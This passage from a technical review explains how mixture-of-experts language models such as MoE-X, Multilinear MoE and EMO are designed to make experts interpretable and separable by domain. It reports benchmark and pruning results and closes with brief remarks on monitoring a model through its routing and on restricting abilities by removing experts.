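Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, put experts into groups that match the hardware. They balance the load between groups and reward confident choices of expert within each group. Their 7-billion-parameter model had 5.6% lower perplexity than OLMoE and a more even load, but their training objective doesn't require the choices to follow a subject either.

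Even clear differences between experts' router weights can come from load balancing. Xiros and colleagues measured how far apart the router weights of eight experts pointed, on a scale where 0 means unrelated directions and about −0.14 is the greatest possible separation. The average was −0.026 with a load-balancing penalty and −0.004 without it.

### Making single experts or neurons readable

Other researchers have aimed for models whose parts each do one describable thing. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, treat all the experts in a layer as one very wide feed-forward block with only a few active neurons. They expected the width to leave room for a separate neuron for each concept, and the sparse activity to stop neurons from interfering with each other.

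Results from small dense models trained on records of chess games supported this. Yang and colleagues measured how well the best single neuron tracked each property of the board, such as where the pieces stood. The widest model averaged an F1 of 0.53. A narrower model with a sparse autoencoder, which had about as many parameters in total, scored 0.45. Wider models have a built-in advantage on this measure because they have more neurons from which to pick the best.

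MoE-X, a mixture by Yang and colleagues, sends each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to count its active neurons would lose the computational savings, so the router estimates the number from the average and spread of each expert's weights. For example, if a typical neuron's input is expected to be one standard deviation below zero, about 16% of the expert's neurons should be active. Yang and colleagues report lower perplexity than GPT-2 and more interpretable neurons than those of sparse autoencoders. But the router isn't designed to group tokens by subject, so MoE-X may make neurons easier to name without making the experts a useful guide to the task.

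*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) tries to make experts interpretable by using very many of them. Storing a separate matrix for each of N experts, with I inputs and O outputs, takes N × I × O numbers. The paper builds all the matrices from R shared patterns, which takes R × (N + I + O) numbers. With 256 experts, 768 inputs, 768 outputs and R = 512, this reduces the count from 151 million to 0.9 million. The layer can then blend all the experts without top-k routing, and it needed no load-balancing loss.

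The researchers mainly tested image classifiers. With 32 experts, one expert handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. With 256, many experts handled a single class of image or a broader category that people would recognise. The researchers report that interventions on individual experts also showed more specialisation as the number of experts grew. However, these classifiers were trained on images that people had already sorted into 1,000 named classes. Training a model to predict the next word involves no such classes, and the paper's only evidence for language is examples from models with up to about 100 million parameters.

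Wang, Bhagia and Min raise a different objection to MoE-X and a related design, Monet ("mixture of monosemantic experts"): making each expert more interpretable doesn't ensure that a group of them can do a task without the other experts. That requires training experts to work in groups.

### Letting documents set the boundaries

EMO, a model that Wang, Bhagia and Min released in May 2026, uses the fact that most documents stay within one domain. Training makes all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts. For each document, every layer does the following:

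1. *Score.* The router gives each token a weight for every routed expert, as usual.
2. *Average.* The layer averages these weights over all the tokens in the document.
3. *Form a pool.* It keeps the d experts with the highest averages.
4. *Route.* Each token picks its top experts from the pool, and the layer rescales the weights so that those in the pool add up to one.

Here is a document of three tokens in a layer with four experts, a pool of two and one expert per token.

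| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Expert 1 |
| Token 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Expert 2 |
| Token 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Expert 1 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 | Pool: 1 and 2 |

Token 2 would normally go to expert 3, but the other tokens in the document keep that expert out of the pool. Expert 2 processes the token instead, with a weight of 0.35 / 0.45 = 0.78. Over many documents, experts that often share a pool learn to handle whole documents together. Training does not specify that two medical articles should use the same pool, so this grouping has to come from the similarity of their hidden states.

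Balancing the load over a few documents at a time conflicts with these pools and made training unstable, so EMO balances it over the global batch.

The pool size d also matters. When Wang, Bhagia and Min fixed d at 32 during training, the model worked best with exactly 32 experts and scored only 33.6 on MMLU with all 128. Drawing d at random for each document, from 8 up to all the routed experts, raised the score with all 128 to 38.1 and also improved it at every smaller size.

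### What EMO gains and loses

The main model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and eight experts run on each token. The researchers trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final stage. For comparison, they also trained a standard mixture-of-experts model with the same architecture on the same data.

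| Test, with all experts available | Standard mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Dividing experts by domain probably lowers performance slightly. EMO is behind the standard model on four of the five rows, and smaller runs on 130 billion tokens show the same pattern, with EMO ahead only on MMLU. The differences are small, and any one of them could be chance. Wang, Bhagia and Min describe EMO as matching the standard model.

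The benefit appears when most of the experts are removed. For each subject area, the researchers ran example questions through the model, ranked each layer's experts by average router weight, and kept only the highest-ranked ones.

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | GSM8K after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 27.8 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 27.1 |
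| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 27.5 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 28.3 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 23.3 |

On MMLU, EMO lost about 1 point with a quarter of its experts kept and about 3 points with an eighth kept. The standard mixture lost about 10 and 15 points. A loss of 15 points would leave it at about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With only eight experts kept, EMO has almost no routing left to do and works like a small dense model, but it still does better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

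A single example question, with a few worked answers in the prompt, was enough to choose a good group of experts. Dong and colleagues' more elaborate selection method did about as well as the router's weights, but the standard mixture still performed poorly with it. Small groups did badly on MMLU's "other" category, which collects unrelated subjects and is excluded from the averages above. Wang, Bhagia and Min take this failure as further evidence that the skills are localised, since a group chosen for one domain should not be good at everything.

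A standard model may gain some of this benefit without being retrained from the start. When the researchers applied the pool rule only in the last 50 billion tokens, about 5% of the training, keeping a quarter of the experts lowered the MMLU score by 3.5 points. That drop is larger than EMO's but much smaller than the standard mixture's 10 points.

### EMO and the four tests

Among the methods here that use no domain labels, EMO has the strongest evidence for containment. Every group keeps the attention blocks and the shared expert, but the standard mixture also keeps them when pruned, and they were not enough to preserve its performance.

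There is also good evidence that people can name the groups. The researchers sorted tokens from 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their routing, and an AI system labelled each cluster. The standard mixture's clusters got labels like "prepositions" and "definite articles", while EMO's included "health, medical & wellness" and "news reporting". EMO's training forces tokens from one document to use similar experts, so part of this difference was inevitable. A better check used 20 million documents that people had already sorted into 24 domains. On a scale where 1 means identical expert use, most pairs of domains scored above 0.6 in the standard mixture and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. Nobody has yet tested whether the labels predict routing on new text, as Lasy and colleagues did for single experts.

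After the first token, routing usually settles into a pattern that often lasts for the rest of the document. The first token has a cluster of its own because the model has no context yet. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that a developer could use these patterns to monitor a model, for example by looking more closely when experts for creative writing run during a mathematics problem. It is still an open question whether a group of experts keeps its role across languages or after further training.

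The separable test matters most for safety, but the researchers have only proposed uses that depend on it. They suggest switching off the experts for gambling or adult content in children's products, and limiting access to biomedical knowledge that someone could misuse. They tested keeping a subject's experts and removing the rest, but not the reverse, so a model may still have an ability after losing the experts for that subject.

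There is reason to expect some of it to remain. The value of d varies evenly between 8 and about 127, so half of all documents train with a pool of more than 67 experts. A biology article will often reach experts outside the 32 that biology uses most, and those experts can learn from it.

EMO is also small. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 100 times as many parameters. EMO solves 12% of school mathematics problems, which is too few to test whether a group of experts could sustain the long reasoning that other pruned models failed at. One experiment suggests that people might be able to maintain the groups separately to some extent. The researchers fine-tuned a group of 32 experts and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not do as well as the group on its own.

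Researchers could test separability directly by removing the top 32 biology experts from the full model and measuring its scores on biology and every other subject. They could then fine-tune it briefly on biology to see how much of the ability the remaining experts had kept. If its biology scores recovered after a few examples, those experts probably still had the ability.
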